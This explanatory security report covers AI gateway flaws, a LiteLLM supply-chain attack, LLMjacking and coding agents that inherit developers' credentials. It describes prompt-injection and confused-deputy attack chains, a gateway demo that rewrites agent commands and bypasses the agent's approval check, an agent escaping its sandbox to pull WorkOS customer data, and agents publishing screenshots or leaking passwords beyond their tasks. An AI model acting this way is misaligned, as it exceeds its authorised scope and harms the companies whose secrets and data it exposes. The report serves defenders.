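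CISA added this flaw to the KEV catalog on June 8. A few days earlier, the security company Horizon3.ai had shown how to exploit it without a key by combining it with a flaw in Starlette, a library that LiteLLM depends on. The Starlette flaw let a caller skip the key check, so administrators should update Starlette to 1.0.1 or later as well as LiteLLM. When The Hacker News (2026) covered the KEV listing, there was no public information about who was attacking, how widely, or whether they were using Horizon3.ai's combination.

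Obsidian Security, which sells security for business software, found the third way in. An ordinary LiteLLM user can create virtual keys and list the functions each key may use. The list is supposed to narrow a key's permissions, but LiteLLM didn't check it against the user's own permissions, so a user could create a key with more access than they had. With that key, the user could reach the function for updating user records and change their own role to administrator. The third flaw was in a feature that lets administrators add Python code to check requests. LiteLLM was supposed to confine this code, but the code could escape and run commands on the server.

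The researchers reported all three flaws on February 19. LiteLLM patched part of the problem within five days, but the last fixes came on April 25, in version 1.83.14. A company that had updated to 1.83.7 because of the other two vulnerabilities was still exposed to part of this chain.

Some danger remains because administrators can still make the gateway start programs, a feature that local MCP servers need. Obsidian Security advises companies to treat any LiteLLM administrator as having full access to the server and to keep the number of administrators small.

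Its researchers also showed that, besides stealing from a gateway, an intruder can use it to run commands on a developer's computer. They took over a test gateway that stood between a model and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. When the developer typed "hello", the gateway replaced the model's answer with a command for the agent to run. Claude Code was set to have an automatic check approve its actions, but that check also went through the gateway, and the researchers altered it too. The command then ran. An attacker who controls the gateway can therefore send commands to the agent without having to manipulate the model, as they would with prompt injection.

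This was a demonstration, but after a real attack, replacing the keys wouldn't remove code that rewrites the model's answers. LiteLLM's administration page doesn't show one of the places where an intruder can install such code, so the company would also have to check the configuration file and the installed program.

### How a security scanner let attackers into LiteLLM's packages

Keeping a gateway off the public internet would have stopped most outsiders from exploiting these flaws. It did not protect against the two malicious versions of LiteLLM that attackers published on March 24, 2026, on PyPI, the public index from which Python developers install software.

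The attackers got in through Trivy, a tool that searches software for known vulnerabilities. LiteLLM's build system, which tests and publishes new versions, ran Trivy automatically. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) links the attack to a campaign that began with the compromise of Trivy on March 19. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026) name three mistakes of their own that made the attack possible. The build system wasn't set to use a specific version of Trivy, so it could pick up an altered one. All the build steps shared one environment. That environment also contained long-lived credentials for publishing LiteLLM, which the scanner didn't need. The attackers used the stolen credentials to upload their versions directly to PyPI, without changing LiteLLM's public code.

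The two first-hand accounts of how long the packages were available differ by almost two hours. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives "about 40 minutes" from 10:39 UTC. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, when PyPI blocked further downloads. PyPI's figure is the better one to use because PyPI carried out the quarantine. It also recorded the first malware report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, so the packages can't have disappeared after 40 minutes. A timeline from the security company Integrity360 puts the quarantine at 13:38, nearly half an hour later than PyPI's report does. Anyone checking old installation records should use the wider window LiteLLM recommends, from 10:39 to 16:00 UTC.

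The malicious code searched for environment variables, SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords, and Kubernetes access tokens. It encrypted what it found and sent it to an address that looked like one of LiteLLM's own. The second version, 1.82.8, also added a file that Python runs every time it starts, so the code could run even in programs that did not use LiteLLM.

That addition exposed the attack because a bug made the file start copy after copy of itself until the computer crashed, and researchers at the company FutureSearch noticed. Trend Micro concludes that better-written malware would still have been stealing secrets unnoticed. That may be too pessimistic, since PyPI received 13 reports from users, but the crash surely helped reveal the malware.

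PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. It estimates that 40 to 50 percent of LiteLLM installations at the time took the newest version. Many of these installations came from automated build systems, which may install the same package dozens of times a day, so the number of affected companies is much smaller than the number of downloads. People who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image were safe because it used fixed versions of its components.

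OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), a machine-written summary in its AI incident database, gives a later estimate of 2,500 organizations and 434,000 software pipelines. The pipeline figure is harder to accept because it is more than three times the number of downloads. Some companies keep internal copies of packages, so one download can serve several pipelines, but the figure may also include victims of the wider campaign. The figure of 2,500 organizations is more plausible, and TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data*, from August 2026, reports the same number and adds that victims' data had appeared online.

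After the attack, LiteLLM separated the stages of its build process and started moving to short-lived publishing credentials. These changes didn't prevent another malicious release in October, which began with a master key that nobody had revoked, according to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026).

PyPI recommends that developers pin the exact versions they install and wait a few days before accepting new ones. A three-day wait would have kept out both malicious versions. But a company that pins its versions must still install security updates promptly. In March, LiteLLM told users to stay on version 1.82.6 or earlier until it could confirm that a newer one was safe. The advice was sound against the malware, but versions 1.81.16 to 1.82.6 contained the database flaw that LiteLLM disclosed four weeks later. Dholakia and Jaff had written in late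 March that their investigation had found no way to attack the gateway without logging in.

### Why stolen AI access sells

LLMjacking means using stolen credentials to run AI models at the victim's expense. Sysdig named the practice in May 2024, after it saw intruders try stolen cloud keys on Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for using models from Anthropic and other companies. A stolen cloud key can therefore give an attacker access to AI models, even if the key's owner has never used one.

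Stolen AI access is easy to trade. The seller can send the key in a message, and a buyer in another country can use it within seconds. Running a large model for hours is expensive, so the seller can offer a steep discount and still profit. The buyer also gets an account in someone else's name, which is useful to people who have been banned by a provider or who plan to do things that would get them banned.

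Gateways attract attackers because the accounts behind them tend to be large. Clark writes that a single record in LiteLLM's database often holds an OpenAI key with a five-figure monthly limit, an Anthropic key with administrator rights and a Bedrock credential. This is a vendor's impression rather than a count, but a company that needs a gateway probably spends more on models than a hobbyist does.

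Resellers can also put many keys behind their own gateway and offer cheap access to all of them. Obsidian Security warns that such a reseller can read everything its customers send and alter the answers, as Obsidian's researchers did with the test gateway. Customers may not be aware of this risk.

### The breaches of autumn 2026

By early November, three companies that supply software developers had disclosed break-ins. On November 4, *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) linked all three to the theft of AI credentials and the use of AI in attacks. The first two break-ins were quite different from each other.

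The Northflank breach fits LLMjacking. Northflank hosts other companies' applications and stores the environment variables they need. On October 30, it told customers to assume that intruders had decrypted all of these variables, and it later added that users had reported unauthorized use of their AI keys. Bot Mutiny's *Northflank Breach* (2026) reproduces the company's timeline, in which a security alert arrived at 11:43 UTC and a first fix followed 19 minutes later. That quick response couldn't recover any keys already stolen. Customers may have secured their own servers and still had to cancel every key with its provider. At that point, Northflank hadn't said how the attackers got in or how many customers they had affected.

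WorkOS, which sells login systems to software companies, had customer records taken from an internal sales tool. The intruder first got in on October 25 and retrieved records in bulk on October 30. Two days after Arghire's article, WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) traced the access to a security researcher's AI agent that had escaped its testing environment. Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026) adds that the agent was running cybersecurity tests with a tool for simulated attacks, and that WorkOS considers the agent's contact with the company unintended. The incident is an example of a runaway agent and provides little evidence about the market for stolen keys.

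The third company in the headline, Trigger.dev, runs background tasks and agents for developers. The WorkOS example shows that appearing in the headline isn't enough to count Trigger.dev as a case of LLMjacking.

Braintrust, whose service evaluates AI applications, had a similar breach before Northflank. In May 2026, it confirmed that someone had broken into a cloud account that held customers' keys for AI models. Secure Blink (2026) reports that Braintrust asked every customer to replace their keys. The online shop's list of places to check after a leak must therefore include outside services to which a developer once gave a key, perhaps only to try them out.

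Between November 9 and 19, the largest campaign of the autumn broke into web servers through React2Shell, a remote code execution flaw in widely used software for building websites. The automated operation didn't target AI software in particular. CloudSEK's *React2Keys*, published on November 30, reports that it stole more than 50,000 credentials from over 19,000 victims. CloudSEK sells services that monitor for leaked data, but its figures are better supported than most. According to IntelFusions' *Next.js hackers steal AI and cloud keys from exposed servers* (2026), researchers recovered material from the attacker, including a 1.9-million-line log of stolen data.

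The attacker found new targets in Certificate Transparency logs, the same public lists Marr searched for AI servers. The operation checked six of these logs every three minutes, so a new website could become a target within minutes of getting its certificate. On each server, the attacker's program collected environment variables, .env files, cloud credentials and SSH keys. It also connected to the victims' databases and copied their code repositories.

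The stolen credentials were mostly keys and tokens that programs use, though some reports call them "logins". They gave access to accounts with AI providers, clouds, payment services and cryptocurrency exchanges, so the total of 50,000 covers more than AI accounts. The 19,000 victims are probably mostly servers. AIAIAI.FYI's *React2Keys campaign stole 50,000+ credentials from 19,000 hosts via React2Shell flaw* (2026) describes them that way, and CloudSEK links the compromised infrastructure to a little over 400 organizations.

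The campaign also shows that thieves can profit from AI access without selling it. The attacker used AI services to test the stolen keys, and *An AI-assisted hacking campaign stole over 50,000 logins from 19,000 servers* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that the victims paid for most of the operation. *React2Keys Campaign Steals 50,000 Credentials via React2Shell Exploitation* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the attacker was stockpiling the valuable credentials after checking that they worked. The owner of a stockpiled key may see nothing unusual on the bill for weeks, so a normal bill is poor evidence that the key hasn't been stolen.

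### What a daily spending limit does for the shop

Suppose a thief copies the environment variables from the shop's support agent, which include a virtual key with a $100 daily limit and the login for the order database. The thief uses up the limit every day until somebody notices at the end of the third day and cancels both credentials. If the gateway strictly enforces the limit, the stolen use costs at most 3 × $100 = $300.

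The gateway may not enforce the limit firmly, because LiteLLM records spending after it has sent the reply. A thief who sends many requests at once might get past the limit before the gateway has added up the cost. If the limit resets at midnight and the theft begins at noon, 72 hours touch four calendar days, and the bill could reach $400. The shop should also set a limit in its account with the provider, in case the provider key leaks too.

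The limit also applies to the shop's own agent, so once the thief has spent the day's $100, customers get no more answers. This outage may be how the shop discovers the theft, and it is a good reason to alert someone when a key reaches its limit unusually early.

None of this protects the orders, because within minutes of the theft the thief could copy every record that the database login can read. Canceling the login three days later wouldn't bring the copies back. Each day of earlier detection would cut the model bill by up to $100, but detection would save the data only if it came within those first minutes. The shop can limit the data loss in advance by giving the agent a login that reads only one customer's orders at a time.

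## How agents misuse permissions they inherit from people

A coding agent is an AI agent that reads and edits a project's files and runs commands. It usually gets whatever access the developer who starts it already has, whereas the online shop chose which credentials to give its support agent.

### What a coding agent inherits

On most computers, a program's permissions depend mainly on which user started it. When the shop's developer starts a coding agent from a terminal, the agent receives a copy of the terminal's environment variables and can open nearly every file the developer can. As Docker, which sells software for isolating programs, puts it, "The agent runs as you, with your filesystem permissions and your credentials".

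Ganesan (2026), in *Agent Authenticator*, lists the credentials that typically come with a developer's machine:

- An SSH key lets its holder log in to servers as the developer, and often change code in repositories too.
- A cloud profile is the saved login of a cloud provider's command-line program. It permits whatever the developer may do in the company's cloud account, such as starting servers or reading stored files.
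- A repository token may cover every repository the developer can reach, including those that have nothing to do with the agent's task.
- A publishing token for npm, the public index of JavaScript packages, lets its holder release new versions of the developer's packages. Other people's computers may then install those versions automatically.

The developer saved each of these for personal use, perhaps years ago, and nobody decided that the agent should have them. The agent needs none of them to correct a spelling mistake on the checkout page.

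Any program the agent starts inherits the same access. If the agent installs a package, the package's installation script can also read the SSH key, and the agent's safeguards don't monitor what the script does.

Developers also paste keys into configuration files so that an agent can use a tool. GitGuardian, which sells software for finding leaked secrets, found 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub and confirmed that 2,117 of them worked. It criticizes quickstart guides that tell developers to put keys there, but the guides partly reflect how the tools work. Ganesan reports that the security company Astrix analyzed 5,205 open-source MCP servers and found that 53% relied on fixed keys or personal tokens, while only 8.5% used OAuth.

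A small share of the instruction files that tell an agent how to work on a project also contain keys. *The New .env*, by the security company Radware, confirmed keys in 62 of 29,609 files written for Google's Gemini. Including weaker matches, the total was 142, or about 0.5%.

Office workers' agents can inherit access in much the same way. *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (Markovic, 2026) reports that agents built inside customer databases and project trackers often run on employees' credentials and escape the usual checks on devices and identities. The finding comes from Nudge Security, a vendor in this market.

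### How an agent becomes a confused deputy

A confused deputy is a trusted program that is tricked into using its permissions for someone who lacks them. Suppose the shop's developer also maintains a free plugin in a public repository, where anyone can report a bug. The developer asks the coding agent to deal with the latest report.

1. Untrusted text enters. The report describes a real bug, but its author has added an instruction to look something up in the shop's private repository and include it in the public reply.
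2. The model treats the text as an instruction. This step is the prompt injection.
3. A tool call uses a valid credential. The agent reads the private repository with the developer's token, then posts the reply with the same token.
4. The log shows an authorized action. GitHub records that the developer's account read one repository and commented in another, which the developer does every day.

The attacker needs neither a software flaw nor a stolen password, because the token permits each action and GitHub doesn't check who prompted it. *The one about AI guardrails, container escapes, and supply-chain trust*, from Datadog Security Labs, describes a similar chain that starts with a stranger's bug report and passes through a coding agent and a build system to reach a cloud account, with all the parts "doing exactly what they were configured to do".

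This kind of misuse is harder to notice than token theft. A thief who copies the token will probably use it from an unfamiliar address, which a monitoring system can flag. In the plugin example, the token never leaves the developer's computer, so the requests come from a familiar address.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical business example in their May 2026 guidance. An organization lets an agent handle procurement approvals and correspondence with suppliers. To avoid friction, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only at the start. Other agents gradually come to rely on the procurement agent's output. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool that the agent uses and, through carefully worded requests, gets the agent to change contracts and approve payments. No alert goes off,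 and the audit logs look legitimate because a trusted agent took every action.

In this scenario, the tool may have seemed harmless to security reviewers because it couldn't approve payments itself. To see the risk, they would have had to consider what the agent could do after reading the tool's output. Approving payments is the procurement agent's normal job, so an investigator who finds an approval in the log also needs to know which request or document led to it.

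Someone can misuse an agent without hiding any instructions. In another of the agencies' examples, an employee outside the privileged IT group asks an update agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent has permission to delete the logs, so it does. *AI Workflow Flaw Could Let Attackers Access Sensitive Data by Simply Asking* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a real flaw of this sort, which the security company Noma Labs calls Workflow Identity Hijacking. Attackers could use an AI workflow's privileged access to internal data without prompt injection. A filter that looks for hidden instructions won't help with an openly worded request, so the system has to check whether the person asking is allowed to have the result.

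### Five incidents and what made them possible

Ganesan, an independent researcher, examined five publicly documented incidents from 2025 and 2026.

| Incident | What happened | What made it possible |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub MCP injection (2025) | A malicious issue led an agent to copy private repositories' contents into a public pull request | One token covered every repository the user could reach |
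| Comment and Control (2026) | The title of a pull request hijacked several coding agents in automated build systems, and they leaked repository secrets | Secrets were available in the agents' environment |
| Coding-agent exploits (2025–2026) | Malicious branch names leaked tokens, settings files got around trust prompts, and agents wrote outside their sandboxes | The controls ran inside the agent, where repository content could disable them |
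| Nx "s1ngularity" (2025) | Malicious packages collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developer machines | Any local program could read the keys on disk |
| Shai-Hulud worm (2025–2026) | A self-spreading program stole npm and GitHub tokens and published itself in the victims' packages | Long-lived publishing tokens worked from any machine |

A pull request is a proposed code change submitted for review, and an issue is a bug report or request. Anyone can usually submit either to a public repository.

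NSA says the attack in the GitHub case began with a malicious tool, while Ganesan, citing the security firm Invariant Labs, says it began with a malicious issue. Both say the agent had far too much access. The difference matters to defenders because approving only trustworthy tools would not stop an attack that begins with an issue written by a stranger.

For Comment and Control, Ganesan relies on a research note that the Cloud Security Alliance published in August 2026. The agents ran in automated build systems with no developer watching. The row on coding-agent exploits covers several separate weaknesses rather than one incident, and draws on a VentureBeat article about six of them. Ganesan gives no number of victims for any of these first three rows. They are good evidence that the methods work but don't establish how many companies have lost anything.

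The Nx case is better documented. Nx is a software build tool downloaded roughly four million times a week. The security company Snyk traces the attack to August 24, 2025, when someone altered the project's automated build so that it sent the npm publishing token to the attackers. The malicious versions of Nx, which Docker dates to August 26, searched victims' computers for Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q coding agents, prompted them to list sensitive files, then copied secrets to a public GitHub repository. Snyk believes this was one of the first recorded cases of malware using AI agents to find things to steal. The agents were useful to the attackers because they had already inherited permission to read the files.

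In the second wave of the Shai-Hulud worm, GitGuardian found 33,185 different secrets on 6,943 infected machines, almost five per machine. Automated build machines accounted for 59% of the total. These machines also hold keys and often run unattended, though discussions of coding agents focus mostly on developers' laptops. GitGuardian notes that the worm did not need to manipulate an AI agent.

Ganesan finds four classes of failure across the incidents:

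- Secrets lie within reach of the agent and every other local program, and whoever copies one can use it from anywhere.
- Safeguards run inside the agent they are supposed to restrain, so text that misleads the agent can also disable the safeguards.
- Credentials permit much more than the task requires and last much longer.
- Services can't distinguish an agent's actions from those of its user, and no record connects an action to the person who authorized it.

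The causes Ganesan gives for the five incidents fall under the first three classes. Fixing the logs wouldn't have prevented any of these attacks, but it is still worthwhile because poor attribution would have slowed the investigation, as it does in the procurement scenario.

Ganesan proposes keeping agents' keys in secure hardware and judges that this design would have blocked three of the incidents and contained the other two, but has not built a full version.

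An attacker can also plant instructions in the coding agent itself. In 2025, a hacker added a prompt to the official extension for Amazon's Q coding assistant, instructing it to delete users' files and disrupt their Amazon cloud accounts, according to Fortune (2025). The altered extension passed Amazon's checks and was available for two days. The hacker reportedly wanted to embarrass Amazon rather than destroy anything. Avoiding suspicious repositories would not have protected users, because the altered extension came from the official source.

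### When there was no attacker

On November 22, 2026, TechRadar reported that a coding assistant had exposed live passwords during a routine code review. According to *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026), which mentions no attacker, the assistant couldn't find its configuration file and read all of the computer's variables instead. It later reported that it had leaked production passwords and tokens for a human resources system after reading entire configuration files in ten sessions.

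It is unclear who observed the leak. TechRadar tagged the article with NordLayer AI Scout, a product that Udinmwen (2026), in *Businesses can now see how employees actually use AI*, describes as bringing a company's AI tools, prompts and agents into one view. NordLayer may therefore have recorded the sessions with its own software, but the tag doesn't establish that, and NordLayer has a product to sell. The assistant's confession is weak evidence, since a model can write a convincing account of its actions without consulting any record of them. The accident is plausible, but the report remains unconfirmed until someone publishes the logs.

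It is plausible partly because other people have produced something similar in tests. On a personal blog, Roleke describes putting realistic fake secrets into six software projects and recording everything that Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex sent to their model providers. When asked to look around the code and help set up the project, every agent sent at least one secret from each project in every run. That prompt gives an agent good reason to open configuration files, so the result is weak evidence about other tasks. Sending a password to a model provider is much less serious than publishing it, but the password has still left the company, possibly without the developer knowing.

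In a larger accident, coding agents put more than 13,000 internal screenshots from developers at over 300 organizations in public GitHub repositories, where researchers at the security company Glow found them. *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the screenshots included billing records. According to *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself* (Heaton, 2026), developers had asked the agents to show what a page looked like before and after a change. GitHub's command-line program couldn't attach a picture to a pull request, so the agents created new public repositories, uploaded the pictures there and linked to them. Glow reproduced the behavior in a laboratory and recorded the agent's explanation, which makes this much stronger evidence than the report about the missing configuration file.

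In 93% of the cases, the repository belonged to an employee's personal account, so a company that searched only its own GitHub pages would have missed it. Programs that scan code for passwords wouldn't have found the leak either, because they read text rather than pictures. The agents could post the pictures there only because the developers' credentials let them create public repositories, a permission the task didn't require.

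A safeguard in Claude Code can expose passwords. The tool asks for permission before it runs certain commands, and developers can tell it not to ask again. It then saves the approved command, including any password in it, in a settings file. If the developer publishes the project with that file, the password becomes public. According to The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026), the security company Apiiro found 2,539 credentials in 1,994 public repositories.

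The breakdown of that total is less certain. The Hacker News reports 1,122 public copies of the file. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) instead reports 1,122 secrets in such files and another 1,160 in older versions, shared settings and chat transcripts, which together fall 257 short of the total. Either way, a company whose developers use Claude Code should check its repositories for these files.

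Accidents of this kind may be common. OECD's *AI Coding Assistants Drive Surge in Secret Leaks on GitHub* (2026) cites GitGuardian data in which AI-assisted changes to public code leaked secrets at twice the rate of human developers' changes in 2025. The assistants may not have caused the difference, because projects written with AI may use more outside services, and so more keys.

After an accident, the company still has to cancel the exposed credentials because strangers may have copied them, even though there is no intruder to remove. Agents can also harm other companies, even during testing. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents accessed outside companies' systems during security evaluations. *AI Agents Have Become an Insider-Risk Problem* (Schuett, 2026) discusses the episode as a warning about autonomous software.

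### Making the model resist bad instructions

One response is for developers to improve the model's judgment by training it to ignore instructions in documents, filtering its input and output, and writing rules about what it must keep confidential. These measures make an attacker's work harder. NVIDIA's security testers found that output filters hindered their attacks, and that they had to restart and manipulate sessions when an agent began refusing requests.

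Business Quarter's *AI agents disclose confidential corporate information* (2026) reports that agents disclosed confidential information in 87 of 100 simulated business tasks that involved publishing material outside the company. Cyberhaven, a data security company that sells protection against such leaks, designed the tasks and ran the tests with five AI models, so the 87% shouldn't be taken as the leak rate in ordinary offices. The tests also measured how the models handle confidential material, not how well they resist an attacker. Still, the result gives companies that rely on agents to identify confidential material reason to worry.

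A field experiment from September 2026 is closer to real use. Many websites offer a guide for AI models in a file called llms.txt. Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026) describes how researchers found 8,265 such files, 120 of which pointed to software packages or internet addresses that nobody had registered. The researchers registered a handful of these names and uploaded packages that reported back when a computer ran them. The first report from a Fortune 500 company arrived within an hour, and a few dozen more followed from large companies and startups. The records showed that coding agents were involved, including Claude, Codex and Nous Research's Hermes.

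The researchers couldn't count the agents that read the files and installed nothing, so they couldn't calculate a failure rate. Even a model trained to be very good at recognizing manipulation could have followed the files, because they contained no hostile instructions, only a recommendation from a real website to install a package that didn't exist yet.

Even a model that rarely follows planted instructions may not be safe from a persistent attacker. Suppose each planted instruction has an independent 1% chance of working. An attacker who plants 100 of them has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) that at least one works. Attackers can also learn from their failures and change the wording. Planting an instruction often takes no more effort than opening an issue, so they can keep trying.

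A model's bad decision does the most damage when other controls have also failed. Antipov (2026), in *$600.000 улетели в трубу* on a Russian security news site, reports that $600,000 was lost after an AI agent judged it reasonable to give an attacker a secret key. Authorization had silently stopped working, and researchers had attributed the anomalies to planned tests. By then the company was depending on the agent's judgment, and better judgment might have prevented the loss.

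### Restricting what the agent can do

The other response is to assume that the model will sometimes follow bad instructions and to limit what it can do when that happens. The limits have to be outside the agent, because a stranger's text may override an instruction not to read a private repository. If the agent's token doesn't cover that repository, GitHub will refuse the request even if the agent follows the stranger's text.

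These limits also protect against accidents. A coding agent that can't create public repositories can't publish screenshots in one, and an agent that starts without the production passwords can't leak them while looking for a missing file. A separate service called a credential broker can make authenticated calls for the agent so that the agent never sees the key. A better-behaved model would have made no difference against the Shai-Hulud worm, but limits would have helped, because a worm that arrives the next day can do little with a publishing token that expired within minutes.

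When the owner of a system restricted its network connections to what the agent needed, NVIDIA's testers had to send all their actions through the agent. This made their work slower and its results less reliable. NVIDIA doesn't give numbers, and the restriction didn't stop the testers, but slowing attackers gives the owner more time to notice them.

Limiting an agent's permissions can't prevent misuse of the ones it needs. Suppose the shop lets its support agent issue up to 20 refunds a day, each for no more than $50. A customer who successfully plants instructions could still cost the shop $1,000 a day, and every refund would look authorized. Without the limits, the loss could be many times larger. The shop could reduce the loss further by allowing refunds only on the order under discussion, but a customer could still get a refund for a kettle that arrived undamaged.

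A support agent has to read a customer's order and write to that customer, so no restriction on its tools will ensure that the message is accurate or contains only what the customer should know. Permissions that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. For example, an agent that may read private notes and post public replies could leak the notes. Removing either permission would prevent this, but might also stop the agent from doing its job.

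Some companies try to close this gap by having a person approve risky actions. Ganesan warns that people may approve requests without reading them when the requests are frequent, and says researchers still need to study how carefully people review them. The "don't ask again" button exists because developers get tired of being asked. The shop would do better to request approval only for the few actions it can't easily undo, such as publishing a package or sending a large refund, and to keep the credentials for those actions away from the agent until someone approves.

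## How a leaked master key led to a malicious software release

In October 2026, an attacker published a malicious version of the LiteLLM gateway. LiteLLM's release process required approval from a second person, but the attacker used a stolen token to supply it. The attack began with a key to the company's agent platform. LiteLLM had published the key by mistake in May, then noticed and removed it from public view, but never revoked it.

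*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) gives the company's account. Jensen is the company's director of security, and Wang is one of its engineers. Most of the exact times come from The Hacker News.

### From a configuration file to a release

LiteLLM's Agent Platform runs coding agents that propose changes to code on GitHub. Jensen and Wang call it experimental, although Dholakia and Jaffer had called it "our biggest bet yet" in *May Townhall Updates*. The company's own copy was a production system under the four tests because it held a working GitHub token and an outsider with the right key could reach it.

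On May 27, a configuration file containing the platform's master key went into a public repository. LiteLLM quickly overwrote the file's history and noted that the exposed keys needed revoking, but it didn't revoke the master key. Overwriting the history doesn't affect copies people have already downloaded, and GitHub can still show an overwritten version to anyone who knows its identifier.

| Time in 2026 (UTC) | Event |
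|---|---|
| May 27 | LiteLLM publishes the master key, then replaces the file |
| October 10 | The attacker enters the platform with the key and takes a GitHub token belonging to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organization |
| October 10, 22:11–22:12 | The attacker uses automated build jobs to obtain two engineers' tokens, and deletes the records minutes later |
| October 21, 10:08–11:08 | The attacker overrides protections and alters the release process |
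| October 21, 11:39 | Version 1.107.0 appears on PyPI |
| October 21, 11:46 | Malicious Docker images appear |
| October 21, 11:53–11:54 | The attacker deletes the records of the release |
| October 21, 12:06 | Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security company Upwind, reports the attack |
| October 21, shortly before 13:00 | LiteLLM learns of the malicious release |
| October 21, 13:23 | PyPI quarantines it |
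| October 21, 14:20 | The last malicious Docker images are gone |

The key had been exposed for 136 days before its first reported use, and the malicious release followed 11 days later. The package was on PyPI for about 104 minutes. The Docker images stayed up for 154 minutes, partly because it was early morning in California and LiteLLM had to wake the people who had access to its Docker registry. If Machluf's report went to LiteLLM, no one there acted on it for most of an hour.

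### How one token gave control of the code

The agents needed a GitHub token to propose changes, and someone gave the platform one from GitHub's command-line program. The token had the full permissions of an organization owner, so anyone who had it could read and change every repository LiteLLM kept on GitHub. LiteLLM could instead have created a separate account for the agents with access to a few repositories.

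The owner's account used two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. That didn't help, because GitHub issues this kind of token after the owner has passed the check. GitHub also asks owners to confirm their identity again before some sensitive actions, but according to Jensen and Wang, this step doesn't apply to command-line tokens.

The attacker then targeted the secrets that LiteLLM's automated build jobs used to log in to other services. They created temporary branches, which are separate working copies of the code, and added jobs that sent the secrets to an outside address. Two of these secrets were tokens belonging to engineers who could approve changes.

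After the attack in March, LiteLLM's founders reported that they had removed roughly 6,000 open branches to prevent abuse and had replaced all the affected credentials. But deleting old branches does little to stop someone who can create new ones, and the agent platform's key was created and exposed after this cleanup.

The attacker also obtained tokens for several other internal systems and searched those systems mainly for keys to AI providers. This suggests the attacker wanted AI access from the start and saw the malicious release as a way to collect much more of it. Jensen and Wang don't draw that conclusion.

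### Why approval by two people failed

The attacker first tried to change the release process by proposing a change and getting it approved. This failed because LiteLLM had heavily restricted who could approve changes to that repository. The attacker then used the owner's token to turn off the restrictions and made the release process fetch its code from "Berri-AI/litellm", a lookalike of the real "BerriAI/litellm".

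Publishing the result still took two accounts. Normally, an authorized engineer starts a release and a special account approves it. That account works only from a physical device in LiteLLM's office. Earlier that week, the company had relaxed the rule to let any two engineers start and approve a release, so that it could publish more often and add bug fixes to older versions. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

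Requiring two approvals protects against one careless or dishonest employee. It protects against a thief only if the two approvals are hard to steal together, and here the attacker had collected both engineers' tokens within about two minutes. GitHub couldn't detect that neither engineer was present. The office device would have been a better second approval because the attacker couldn't have used it just by copying secrets from a build job.

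Even so, restoring the stricter rule wouldn't have been enough because, as Jensen and Wang point out, anyone with the owner's token could have relaxed or removed it. They believe the attacker used the engineers' tokens to avoid conspicuous entries in the audit log.

The same owner could switch off both the restricted approvals and the release rule, so these separate settings offered little independent protection once the attacker had the owner's token. The fuller account therefore contradicts LiteLLM's first incident post, on October 21, which said that the attacker had to compromise "multiple independent security controls".

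The attacker left conspicuous traces. Changes to the release protections began 91 minutes before the package appeared, just after three in the morning in California. An alert could have prevented the release if it had woken someone who recognized the problem and locked the owner's account in time.

Checking the release's digital signature wouldn't have protected users either, because LiteLLM's genuine release process built and signed the malicious version. A valid signature confirmed where the package came from, but the process had used the attacker's code.

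### What LiteLLM established and what remains inference

Jensen and Wang write that they are confident about the sequence of events. Their report is LiteLLM's account of its own failure, but it includes several embarrassing details the company could have left out, which makes it more credible. Outsiders could also observe the publication times themselves.

The report replaced an earlier explanation that still circulates. A Korean summary from October 23, *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), gives LiteLLM's first theory, that the attacker found developers' tokens in the logs of an internal LiteLLM server exposed to the internet. A company that relied on that theory might clean up its logs but overlook old keys. LiteLLM has left the early updates online with a note that some of their assumptions were wrong.

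Even if every step in the report is correct, it is unclear when the key was first found and why the attacker waited 11 days after obtaining the tokens. The earliest use of the key that LiteLLM reported was on October 10, but someone could have found it months earlier, and the attacker is known to have deleted records elsewhere. The approval rule was relaxed more than a week after the attacker took the engineers' tokens. The attacker may have noticed the change and seized the opportunity, or may have been ready to publish anyway.

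### Which controls would have broken the chain

The costs below are rough estimates, not LiteLLM's figures. The last column shows what an attacker could still have done if LiteLLM had added only that row's control.

| Link in the attack | Control | Likely cost | What would have remained open |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM publishes the key | A scanner that blocks uploads containing keys | About an hour to set up, then occasional false alarms | Any other way into the platform, and any key the scanner misses |
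| The key keeps working | Revoking it on May 27 | Minutes, plus updating whatever uses the key | Any other way into the platform, which still held the owner's token |
| An outsider can reach the platform | Accepting connections only from the company's network | A few hours, and some inconvenience for remote staff | Access through an employee's compromised computer |
| The platform holds an owner's token | A separate account that can only propose changes to selected repositories | About a day | Malicious proposals, and theft of secrets from build jobs if the account can influence them |
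| Build jobs contain engineers' tokens | Short-lived tokens limited to each job | Several days of changes to the jobs | The whole attack, since the owner's token could remove the approval rule |
| The owner's token overrides the release protections | Final approval in a system that GitHub owners can't change | A slower release process and a second system to maintain | Theft of code and secrets, but not a release through this process |
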